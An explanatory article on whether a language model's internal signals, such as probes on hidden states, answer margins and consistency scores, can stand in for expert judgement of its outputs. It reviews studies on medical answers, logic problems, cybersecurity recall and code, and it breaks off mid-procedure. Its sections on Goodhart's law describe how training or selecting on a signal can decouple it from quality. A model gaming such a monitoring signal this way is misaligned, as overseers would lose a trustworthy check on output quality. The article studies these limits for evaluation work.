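# When a Model's Internal Signals Can Stand In for Expert Judgement of Its Output

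## Why experts are scarce and what a substitute signal must do

AI systems now write medical answers, programs and protein designs far faster than qualified people can check them. Researchers have therefore looked for numbers that a computer can calculate for every output and that rise and fall with the quality an expert would find. Some are calculated from the finished text, and others, called internal signals, from values the system computes while producing its answer. Whether an internal signal can stand in for an expert depends on the task and, at least as much, on how people use the signal.

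A physician asks two AI systems which laboratory tests to run every year after bariatric (weight-loss) surgery. Both answers are fluent, cite the same surgical society's guidance, and list iron, vitamin B12, vitamin D and calcium. One recommends testing every patient's thiamine, zinc and copper each year and leaves out vitamin A. The other includes vitamin A and recommends several tests only for particular operations or symptoms. The answers also differ on how often to test in the second year. A reader without clinical training can't tell which list is better, so an expert has to judge them.

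This pair comes from Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, who had practising US physicians compare answers from four AI systems to 620 questions that doctors had really asked. OpenEvidence, the company behind one of the four systems, emailed 12,000 physicians to find raters. Of these, 214 responded and 149 finished. (OpenEvidence also paid the raters, and its product came out on top, though outside academics planned the analysis and ran it without knowing which system was which.)

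### What expert judgement costs, and how far experts agree

Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*, reported that Mercor, a San Francisco firm that hires professionals to grade and train AI systems, advertises an average rate of $86 an hour and pays out about $2 million a day. Mercor's archived *Medical Expert* job listing offers doctors $130 to $150 an hour plus a bonus. *ProMedical* (2026), a project on training medical models, paid physicians with at least five years of practice $4 for each item they judged, which would buy less than two minutes at Mercor's rates for doctors.

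A quick comparison takes about two minutes; the median rating in the study by Feng and colleagues took 127 seconds. More careful work takes much longer. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* that clinicians needed about ten minutes to grade one AI summary of a patient's record. Graders for GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, had to open spreadsheets, slide decks and design files, and their comparisons took over an hour on average (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, which comes to roughly 2,000 hours, or a working year for one person. At $86 an hour, that would cost about $170,000 for every new model. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the rate and the hours come from different companies.

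Another expert may still dispute a label that costs this much. In GDPval, two experts agreed 71% of the time. In the OpenEvidence study, agreement ranged from 74% to 77%, but Feng and colleagues counted two physicians as agreeing if their ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale. Two people rating at random would meet that standard 52% of the time. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the five qualities the physicians rated, and only 0.09 for the fifth, how easy an answer is to verify.

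The largest body of data on disagreement among physicians is HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, which 262 physicians helped to build. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements of whether an answer met a given criterion. Most cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians mattered very little. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in grades and the criterion explained 15.8%, which left 81.8% to the individual case and to chance. Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones. This is partly because a case with a pass rate near 50% has more room for disagreement, but a weaker version of the pattern remained after a check for this effect. The odds of disagreement were about two and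 a half times higher when the question lacked context, while real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Better-specified questions would still remove only a little of the disagreement, because missing context explained about 3% of it.

Raw agreement can also make graders look more consistent than they are. If two graders each mark a random 95% of a weak model's answers wrong, they will agree on about 90% of the answers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found this effect with two small models whose answers were mostly incorrect. Physicians' observed agreement on those answers was high, but their chance-corrected agreement was lower.

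One way to save money is to have another language model do the grading, but results vary considerably between settings. Croxford and colleagues gave a model the same scoring form that physicians had used for record summaries. Each summary took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents to score, and the model's scores on the 40 test summaries closely matched the physicians' median scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect). Feng and colleagues had three leading models repeat the physicians' comparisons. The models mostly picked the same winner, but their rankings of the four systems correlated with the physicians' at 0.47, 0.27 and −0.20, with the negative result coming from a model that favoured its own answers. These figures are rough, because with only four systems to rank, one swapped pair moves the correlation on a single quality by a third, but they are still poor enough to explain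 the interest in other kinds of signals.

### What researchers can read inside a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Each token passes through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a vector for that token, often thousands of numbers long, called the hidden state. Attention carries information between positions. It updates a token's hidden state using a weighted mix of information from other tokens, or from patches of an image, with weights that add up to one. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

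A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's hidden states. To build one for correctness, researchers run the model on a set of questions, save the hidden state *h* at a chosen layer and token, and label each answer right or wrong. They then fit weights *w* and an offset *b* so that σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) is near 1 for right answers and near 0 for wrong ones, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model does not change. The choice of labels matters because a probe trained on exam keys learns to predict those keys, which may differ from a specialist's judgement.

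A feature is a direction in a model's hidden states that tracks one recognisable property, such as whether the text is about a fracture. A probe's weights also define a direction, but that direction may not track a single property a person could name. It may mix the subject of the question, the length of the answer and the model's familiarity with the material.

Grounding is the degree to which an output depends on the evidence the model was given, such as an image or a document. An output can be correct without being grounded. A model that writes "no fracture" for every X-ray will be right about most patients, even though its reports don't depend on the images. Attention weights on the image are weak evidence of grounding, since a model can attend to a region that doesn't affect its answer.

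Researchers can also use a signal to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward may come from a person or a test, and researchers have also tried using a probe's score or the model's own certainty.

An output-side signal needs no access to the model's inner workings. Examples include the answer's text and length, the verdict of a second model that reads the text, and the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, which many services return with it. The full probability distribution over all possible next tokens counts as internal because it is usually available only to someone who runs the model. The boundary is a little arbitrary, but it reflects the access a user needs. A user can get output-side signals from a rented model but needs the model's weights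 for most internal ones.

The best-known output-side signal of recent years is semantic entropy, from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). The procedure asks the model the same question several times (ten, in most of the experiments) and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers share a group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If *p* is the share of probability in each group, the semantic entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*. It is zero when every answer has the same meaning and grows as the meanings vary. If a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes names the right mutation and sometimes a neighbouring one, it gets a high score, which correctly marks its answers as unreliable. Semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors like this but misses consistent ones,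 because a model that learned the wrong mutation from its training data and repeats it in all ten answers gets a score of zero.

### How to score a signal

The usual measure of a signal is AUROC, the chance that the signal scores a random good output above a random bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC is a weak guide to how useful a signal will be in practice, because it doesn't account for how common errors are.

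Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 50 of them are wrong. A check flags 80% of the wrong answers and passes 80% of the right ones. If the check gives only a yes-or-no result, its AUROC is 0.80.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Cleared | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 17% of the 230 flagged answers are wrong, so about five in six flags are false alarms. The 770 cleared answers still contain 10 errors. The check is useful for deciding what the expert reads first, because the flagged answers contain 40 errors, while 230 answers picked at random would contain 11 or 12. Whether it can replace the expert depends on how much harm the 10 remaining errors could do, since 10 wrong drug doses are more serious than 10 clumsy summaries. It also depends on the error rate. If 300 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same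 check would flag 380, of which 63% would be wrong, and nearly one in ten cleared answers would be an error.

Disagreement among experts also limits what such figures can show. Suppose a perfect signal flags the 50 wrong answers among the original 1,000, but the experts mislabel 10% of answers at random. Their labels then mark 140 answers as wrong, of which 95 are actually correct. Measured against these labels, the perfect signal catches 32% of the "errors" and has an AUROC of 0.66. A low score can therefore come from bad labels as easily as from a bad signal, and readers cannot tell which unless the study reports how far its experts agreed.

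A signal is calibrated if its scores match the share of answers that are right, so that nine in ten answers scored 0.9 are right. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. A signal can also be calibrated without ranking answers at all. If 950 of 1,000 answers are right, giving every answer a score of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an expert choose which to read. Anyone setting a threshold, such as "send to a doctor below 0.8", needs both calibration and good ranking.

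Incremental value is how much an internal signal improves prediction when added to all the output-side signals. For example, in the comparisons that Feng and colleagues collected, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won on accuracy more often than it lost when its answer was the longer of the two (by 6 points), and lost more often than it won when its answer was the shorter (by 26 points). Longer answers may really have been better, but a probe that had picked up only length would still do better than chance on such data, and so would a character count. A fair test fits one predictor on length, token probabilities, repeated answers and any other signals available from outside the model, fits a second with the internal signal added, and compares the two on cases that neither has seen.

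Transfer means that a signal fitted on one kind of case still works on another. Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a probe on the model's final hidden state across 30 combinations of models and question sets, using reference answers to judge correctness. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79. The probe averaged 0.69, about the same as plain entropy over token sequences, and it did worse when applied to a different set of questions from the one it was trained on. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training examples. The models in that study, such as LLaMA 2, are several generations old, so the figures don't show how well probes work now. But comparing an internal signal with a good output-based one, on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, is the right design, and many later studies do only part of it.

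### Surrogate endpoints and Goodhart's law

Medicine has long used stand-in measurements. A trial that waits for heart attacks or deaths can take years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) describes these measures as events in the course of a disease that people believe to be precursors of the outcome they care about. Blood pressure works as a stand-in because, although patients can't feel the effect of lowering it, several trials have shown that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes. Researchers testing a new blood-pressure drug therefore only have to show that it lowers blood pressure.

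Irregular heartbeats looked like another good surrogate, but some drugs that suppressed them increased deaths. Patients who have frequent premature beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in the late 1980s to test whether suppressing the beats with drugs saved lives. The investigators randomly assigned patients to a drug or placebo only after confirming that the drug suppressed their premature beats, so by the surrogate measure it worked in everyone who received it. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or encainide (8.3%) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to the research digest Journal Watch. The investigators had already stopped both drugs in 1989. A successor trial of a third drug ended in 1992, also because of excess deaths, as reported in the review *Wide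 Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

The correlation that motivated the trial was real. Untreated patients with premature beats were more likely to die suddenly, plausibly because damaged heart muscle causes both. The drugs suppressed the beats without repairing the damage, and they introduced a danger of their own. Before the trial, researchers had only observed that premature beats and sudden death were linked, whereas they had accepted blood pressure as a substitute measure after trials in which they changed it and then tracked the outcome.

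The same thing can happen with a model. Easy questions tend to produce both confident hidden states and right answers, so a probe for confidence will predict correctness quite well, even though raising the confidence does not help the model answer hard questions.

Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, in work on monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. When an internal signal loses its relation to quality, a useful word for this is decoupling. It can happen because the cases change, because people select the top scorers, or because a model is trained on the signal. The first of these is a failure of transfer, and it can occur even if nobody has acted on the signal.

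Picking the highest-scoring output favours candidates whose scores are too high by chance, a less obvious problem because selection seems harmless. Suppose the signal equals true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. If someone generates 100 candidates and keeps the top scorer, its score will on average be about 3.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but its true quality will be only about 1.8 above. A perfect signal would have found a candidate about 2.5 above. Selection still helps in this case, but if the errors are occasionally extreme, the top scorers can be mostly outputs that are no better than average.

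Unlike selection, training on a signal can lead the model to produce outputs it would rarely have written before, and it can change the hidden states from which the signal comes. A probe that was accurate on the old model may then be measuring something else.

### Four questions for any signal

People who use such signals seldom check them this closely. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources on how organisations monitor their AI systems after release. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation of it, 24 reported a test offline or under controlled conditions, and nine reported a test in live use. The review lists validating proxies among the work still to be done. Validating an internal signal means answering four questions.

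1. What stood in for the expert? An expert label is a judgement by a qualified person or a laboratory measurement that settles the matter. Many studies use a test suite, an exam key or another model's verdict, which can be perfectly sensible, but the result then concerns that stand-in. Where people did the judging, their rate of agreement belongs next to the AUROC.

2. What simpler signal was the comparison? Beating 0.5 is a low bar. An internal signal has to add something to answer length, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers, all of which are usually cheaper to get.

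3. Did the signal transfer? A probe fitted and tested on the same kind of question may have learned the habits of that question set. Another hospital's patients, another programming language or another family of proteins makes a better test.

4. Did the signal survive being selected or trained on? An AUROC from ordinary outputs describes a signal that nobody has yet acted on. Once people keep only the top scorers, or reward a model for scoring well, the evidence has to come from fresh expert labels on the outputs that result, and even a small sample of these can reveal a large gap.

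## Logic problems: what hidden states add to the visible answer

Researchers can test an internal signal on logic problems without paying experts for labels, because the rules of deduction settle whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave 1,200 candidate conclusions to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and asked whether each one followed. Half of them did, and the model answered YES every time, so it scored 50%, no better than chance. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

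Results like these have led researchers to write that models know more than they show. Villuri and colleagues then measured how much of this gap can be detected only by looking inside the model, and for this task it was surprisingly little.

### How the test worked

The 600 problems came from 30 proof structures, each 8 to 16 steps long and written out in 20 subject areas. The model saw a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and had to say in one word whether the conclusion followed. Each problem had one true conclusion and one foil, a false conclusion that differed from the true one by a single change of meaning. In 527 foils the change turned a statement into its opposite, in 46 it replaced one named thing with another, and in 27 it swapped parts of the sentence. For example, if the true conclusion is that the application builds and the automatic checks mark the module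 as tested, the foil is that the module builds and the checks mark the application as tested. A language model wrote all of these foils. In case they carried some trace of their author, the researchers added 503 foils generated by fixed rules, and the model said YES to those as well.

A probe could do well on such data by learning patterns specific to particular proofs. The researchers therefore trained it on 29 structures, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until they had tested it on every structure. They chose the layer using only the training structures. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 on every structure, compared with only 0.76 for counting the words that a conclusion shared with its premises.

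Some of the 0.96 still has little to do with logic. A probe given only the candidate, without the premises, reached 0.82, and 0.93 on negated foils, probably because a negated sentence often sounds odd by itself. Foils that swapped roles but kept the same words are better evidence, because the probe reached 0.59 on them with the candidate alone and 0.92 with the full problem.

A probe may also do the work itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could recover the right result of a sum even when the model had written a wrong one. The model may have computed the right result, or the probe may have learned to add, since the numbers to be added are also present in the hidden states. Probes could read those numbers in early layers but the right result only in deeper ones. This suggests the model had done at least some of the adding, though the paper doesn't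 claim that the hidden states held a clean copy of the answer. The logic probe showed a similar pattern, with an AUROC of at most 0.60 through layer 4 and about 0.95 by layer 16.

### One number in the wrong place

Before a model writes a token, it computes a score called a logit for every possible token, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. For a YES-or-NO question, the margin is

*m* = logit(YES) − logit(NO),

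which is the logarithm of how many times likelier YES is than NO. The model answers YES when *m* is above zero. A user can often calculate the margin from the token probabilities that a service returns, so it counts as an output-side signal.

Villuri and colleagues ranked the 1,200 conclusions by margin, without a probe or any training, and got an AUROC of 0.89. Valid conclusions tended to have higher margins than foils, but every margin was positive, so the model answered YES every time. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

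The fix is to replace the zero cutoff with a fitted one. When the researchers fitted the cutoff on 29 structures and applied it to the one left out, it came to about 2.93, so a YES was accepted only if the model rated it about 19 times likelier than NO. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the cutoff at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labelled examples, though it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid. Showing the model four worked examples before each question also gave 81%, mostly for the same reason, since the average margin moved almost exactly to zero while the ranking changed much less. Letting the model reason at length before answering gave 90%, as good as the probe.

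Larger models of the same family had less to repair.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one-word answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct after fitting the cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8-billion model did worse than a smaller model because 113 of its 1,200 answers contained neither YES nor NO, but its margin still performed well. At both larger sizes, the probe's lead over the margin was about 0.01, which is small but probably real. The probe helped most on the model's mistakes. It correctly classified 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion model got wrong.

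A cutoff fitted to one way of asking the question may not work well for another. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). A cutoff fitted to one phrasing gave between 63% and 83% accuracy on another. Some failures can't be fixed by changing the cutoff. When the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one order of options, meaning it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards.

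### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the margin with a probe helps show why. If the margin ranks the cases well, the model is miscalibrated, and a new cutoff or a few worked examples will help. If the margin is at chance but a probe ranks the cases well, the verdict is concealed and can only be recovered with access to the hidden states. If both rank the cases badly, the verdict is absent, at least in any form that a linear probe can detect. On the logic problems, Qwen3-0.6B was mainly miscalibrated. The probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher than the margin's, and this difference was the concealed part.

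A test like this is useful only if it can also give a negative result. Villuri and colleagues checked this with a maze task, in which an ant starts at the centre of a grid and follows a list of moves, and the candidate states where it ends up. They made the foils by shuffling the true endpoints among problems with the same number of moves. The coordinates alone therefore don't indicate whether a candidate is correct, and a probe that saw only the candidate scored exactly 0.50. The small model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost no information about correctness to recover, as one would expect if the model couldn't follow the path.

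On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The probe's lead of 0.12 was larger than on the logic problems, and moving the cutoff can't improve results much when the margin ranks so poorly. So the finding that most hidden knowledge is a misplaced cutoff may not extend far beyond the logic task. That finding comes from two artificial tasks and models with at most 8 billion parameters.

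*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports another possible case of concealment. On trials where a model picked the wrong item from a list of candidates, a probe on its final layer identified the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. Whether this is concealment or miscalibration depends on how highly the model's output scores ranked the right item on those trials.

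### When the model writes its own conclusion

Most studies of probes use free text, which has a length and style that a probe can pick up, unlike a one-word answer. Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write the conclusion themselves, and the probes again seemed to predict which conclusions were correct. They then fitted a predictor to ten surface features of the text, such as its length, its format and whether it was complete. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the surface features had an AUROC of 0.95 and the probe 0.82, with correctness judged by two leading language models that agreed on at least 99% of cases. Adding the probe to the surface features brought no improvement.

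The surface features did well because these small models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-conclusions, which anyone can spot without knowing logic. If a model's wrong conclusions were as well formed as its right ones, the surface features would be much less informative, and a probe might add something. The experiment can't settle whether it would, but it does show that a probe's AUROC on free text means little until someone has run the same test on the visible features.

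An earlier version of the experiment also had biased labels, because it counted a conclusion as correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference. Longer and more complete answers share more keywords, and hidden states carry information about length and completeness, so a probe trained on these labels learns to predict the keyword rule. With these labels, the probe scored 0.86 on structures it had never seen, and the surface features scored 0.87. Testing on new structures didn't remove the bias, because it was the same on every structure. Replacing the rule with the two judges cut the share of conclusions counted as strictly correct from 15.7% to 5.5%.

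### Measuring incremental value

Ten surface features are still a modest baseline, since a user can also see token probabilities and ask the same question several times. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined all of this output-side information into one baseline. They grouped it into five blocks: the answer itself, its surface form, its text, the prompt, and a set of generation signals that included token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. A separate predictor for each block produced a score, and another predictor combined the five scores. They then added a sixth score from the hidden states and measured how much the AUROC rose on held-out cases.

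They did this for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, a model read the name and description of an attack technique or a software weakness and had to give its catalogue number. They counted a response as wrong if it contained a number that isn't in the catalogue. A response with a catalogue number that belonged to a different technique or weakness still passed, so the label measures whether the model made up a number more than whether it answered correctly. The other task was a multiple-choice exam with an answer key.

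| | Five output-side blocks | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recall, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| Multiple choice, Llama, with its full response in the baseline | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

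The paper's headline gains from hidden states, about 0.004 for recall and 0.039 for multiple choice, are for Llama, and the exam baseline includes its full response. Llama tends to explain its choice, and the original baseline left out the clues in those explanations. Including them reduced the apparent gain from hidden states by a third. Qwen's recall gain also reached 0.004 after the researchers changed how they extracted its hidden states.

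On recall, hidden states did very well alone but added almost nothing to the visible answer. For Qwen, the catalogue number alone gave 0.983, because the same numbers appeared in the training and test cases and a predictor could learn which ones exist. On the exam, hidden states did worse than on recall, but they beat all five blocks combined, and adding them gave a much larger gain.

Part of that difference arises because the baseline left little room for improvement on the logic problems. An AUROC of 0.989 means the baseline misranks 1.1% of pairs of right and wrong answers, and hidden states removed about 14% of those errors. On the exam, with Llama's full response in the baseline, they removed about 17%. By this measure, hidden states made a similar, modest contribution on both tasks.

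One more run shows how easily a weak baseline can mislead. Without the generation signals, Qwen's exam baseline fell to 0.568, and the gain from hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257. Reported alone, that gain would look impressive, but the final predictor was worse than before (0.825 against 0.849).

### Choosing which answers to review

A gain of a few hundredths in AUROC may still matter to someone who can review only a few answers. Gulati and Wunder (2026) studied that situation in *Auditing the Judge*. Three open models solved problems from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), then judged whether their own solutions were correct. The output-side signal was the probability of YES in that judgement. The internal signal came from a probe, here a small neural network, applied to activity recorded from the model's attention heads as it gave the verdict. Attention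 heads are the parts of a layer that carry information between positions. Answer keys supplied the labels.

In a review of 5% of the answers, the probe's ranking caught more errors than the model's own verdict for all three models on both sets, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The gain was largest for Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, where the model got about 80 of 1,319 problems wrong. A reviewer with time for 66 answers would find about 39 of those errors by following the probe, about 21 by following the verdict probabilities, and four by picking at random.

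The small gains look better given the review budget. Llama got nearly half of the MATH problems wrong, so reviewing 5% of its answers can catch at most about 10% of its errors. The verdict probabilities caught 8.0% of the errors and the probe caught 10.1%, which means practically every answer the probe picked was wrong.

AUROC can hide such differences because it averages over every possible budget. If π is the share of answers that are wrong, then

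average share of errors caught = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC,

where the average runs over all budgets from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything. For Qwen on GSM8K, the verdict probabilities had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe (0.873 against 0.858), but at a 5% budget the probe caught 40% of errors and the verdict 31%. By a 20% budget, the advantage had disappeared for Qwen and Gemma on that set.

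This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the small gains that Li and colleagues found, because the two studies made different comparisons. Gulati and Wunder compared a probe trained on thousands of labelled answers with one untrained probability. They say a fairer comparison would be with a predictor trained on that probability, surface features and agreement between samples. Li and colleagues built something close to that predictor but reported AUROC, which is a poor measure of performance in the top 5% of a ranking. We don't yet know whether a probe still helps with a small budget once the five blocks are in use, but either team could probably find out from data it already has.

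Surface features may account for some of this advantage. In another part of their study, Gulati and Wunder used the scores to choose which 10% of GSM8K problems should get five fresh attempts and a majority vote. Compared with choosing at random, the probe raised Llama's accuracy by 2.2 points and Gemma's by 0.9. Seven surface features, such as word count and the size of the final number, raised accuracy by 1.2 and 0.6 points, so more than half of the benefit was available without using hidden states.

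The probes also transferred badly. A probe trained on one set of problems and tested on the other had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.27 lower than a probe trained on the target set, and in five of six cases it did worse than the untrained verdict probability. The sets also differed in numerical precision and in the length allowed for answers, so the change of problems may not explain the whole drop. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) found an even sharper drop in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* when they trained linear probes on two of three sets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions) and tested on the third. The AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. Retraining on each new set is easy for arithmetic because the labels are free, but for medical answers it would mean paying physicians again for each new setting.

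### When two probes agree

One safeguard is to use two probes and trust an answer only when they agree about it. Its value depends on whether the probes make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. Both are then right on 64% of answers and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time (64/68). An expert would only have to look at the other 32%. But if their errors coincide, the probes always agree and are still right only 80% of the time. In general, if *c* is the share of answers on which both are wrong, their accuracy when they agree is

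(0.6 + *c*) / (0.6 + 2*c*).

Halfway between the two cases, at *c* = 0.12, it is 86%.

Probes on two different models may not make independent errors. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a given model would answer it correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. The other model's states usually worked about as well. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe can predict correctness fairly well by recognising hard questions. Two probes that both rely on this will both be wrong when a model gets an easy question wrong.

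Ashuach and colleagues also tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes of a model's own hidden states now did consistently but slightly better than probes of the other model's, though all the probes did much worse than on the full set. In mathematics, a model's own states still had no advantage. A second probe is therefore likely to add the least new information on reasoning problems, where a second opinion would be welcome. Counting how often both probes are wrong on the same answer, across a few hundred labelled answers, would show whether this is the case.

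The same finding is useful in practice, because a user can run text from a rented model through an open one and probe the open model's hidden states. In Mrykhin and Malykh's trivia tests, the largest model was usually the best detector, whichever model had written the answer. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to locate the word at which a false passage begins. A second model's hidden states were sometimes at least as useful for this as those of the model that wrote the passage, even when the second model was smaller. This signal requires no access to the original model, so it belongs in the output-side baseline. Li and colleagues didn't include it in their five blocks, and their gains might have been smaller if they had.

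### Consistency across samples, layers and steps

Other internal signals measure consistency. Semantic entropy compares the meanings of repeated answers, and a similar comparison is possible between the hidden states behind them. The best-known version is EigenScore, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*. The procedure samples ten answers to a question and takes one vector for each, the hidden state of its last token in a middle layer. It then computes the covariance matrix of the ten vectors, which records how they vary together, and averages the logarithms of its eigenvalues:

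EigenScore = (1/*K*) Σ log λᵢ,

where *K* is the number of answers and each λ measures the spread in one direction. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the vectors nearly coincide, most eigenvalues are close to zero and the score is very low. A high score suggests that the model is guessing.

Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer, or if a language model scored the two as similar enough. On questions about a passage of conversation, EigenScore reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for comparing the words of the ten answers. The two methods tied on trivia, where most answers are a word or two.

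Much of EigenScore's apparent success depended on the word-overlap labels. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested it again on two newer models and three question sets, once with word overlap and once with GPT-4o-mini judging each answer against the reference. On 200 answers that three people had also labelled, GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels far better than word overlap did. With GPT-4o-mini's labels, EigenScore's average AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.69 on one model and from 0.82 to 0.66 on the other. Semantic entropy, which uses the text of the repeated answers instead of their hidden states, did better, scoring 0.76 and 0.71. The paper also found that simple measures of answer length often did as well as the elaborate methods.

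The title of *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) refers to detecting "representational inconsistencies", which can mislead. The detector is a probe, a small neural network trained on the hidden states of one middle layer, and it doesn't compare layers or samples. It appears to be a good probe. With GPT-4o checking answers against a reference, it had the best AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations of model and question set, and on trivia with Qwen2.5-7B it scored 0.94 against 0.78 for semantic entropy. The researchers picked the best layer for each combination, which inflates the result somewhat, and they didn't test answer length. The detector also transferred fairly well, with most AUROCs above 0.72 on question sets it had not trained on. Three of the four sets have short factual answers, and the fourth is a multiple-choice exam that often needs several steps of reasoning. Mrykhin and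 Malykh's probes failed on new sets, probably, they think, because their trivia, arithmetic and medical questions differed so much in answer format and in the kind of error.

Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can't catch reasoning slips or errors that a model learned from false training data. *D-Score* (2026), which does look at how hidden states change during a single pass through the model, has a similar limit because it defines its target as claims that the model itself treats as false or uncertain. That definition excludes confident mistakes. Semantic entropy misses them too, and they are often where a specialist is most useful.

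Consistency from one reasoning step to the next has been an even worse predictor of whether the final answer is correct. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models chains of arithmetic containing corrupted steps, and their probes detected the corruption almost perfectly. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that a warning signal lasting several steps would be a better guide to a wrong final answer than a single high reading. But persistence failed to separate right final answers from wrong ones, and the probes were uninformative about whether the final answer was correct.

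## Code: finding the correct program without running it

Code, like logic, is easy for researchers to label. They run a program against a set of tests and count it as correct if it passes them all. Working programmers often have incomplete tests or none, and testing every candidate takes time when a model writes ten versions of the same function. A signal from the model's hidden states could show them which version to read first. But researchers have fitted nearly all such signals to test results, and tests cover only part of what an experienced programmer looks for.

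### A direction for correctness

One task in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, is to write a function that adds up the odd values at even positions in a list. Python counts positions from zero, so for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the function should add 5 and 7 and return 12. One model-written attempt is tidy and runs without an error, but it loops over positions 1, 3, 5 and so on, so it returns 1.

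Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, found that CodeLlama 7B gives this incorrect attempt a higher probability than a correct solution. Ranking the programs by the model's stated confidence in each didn't put the correct one first either. They then looked for a direction in the model's hidden states that would rank it first.

1. For each task in a small fitting set, they paired a program that passes the tests with one that fails. They put each program in a prompt with its task and ran the model over it without letting it write anything.
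2. At every layer, they saved the hidden state of the last token and subtracted one program's vector from the other's.
3. They centred these difference vectors by subtracting their mean, then found the direction *v* along which they vary most (the first principal component). The labels settled which end of *v* meant "correct".
4. They tried each layer's direction on a second set of pairs and kept the layer that most often put the correct program first.
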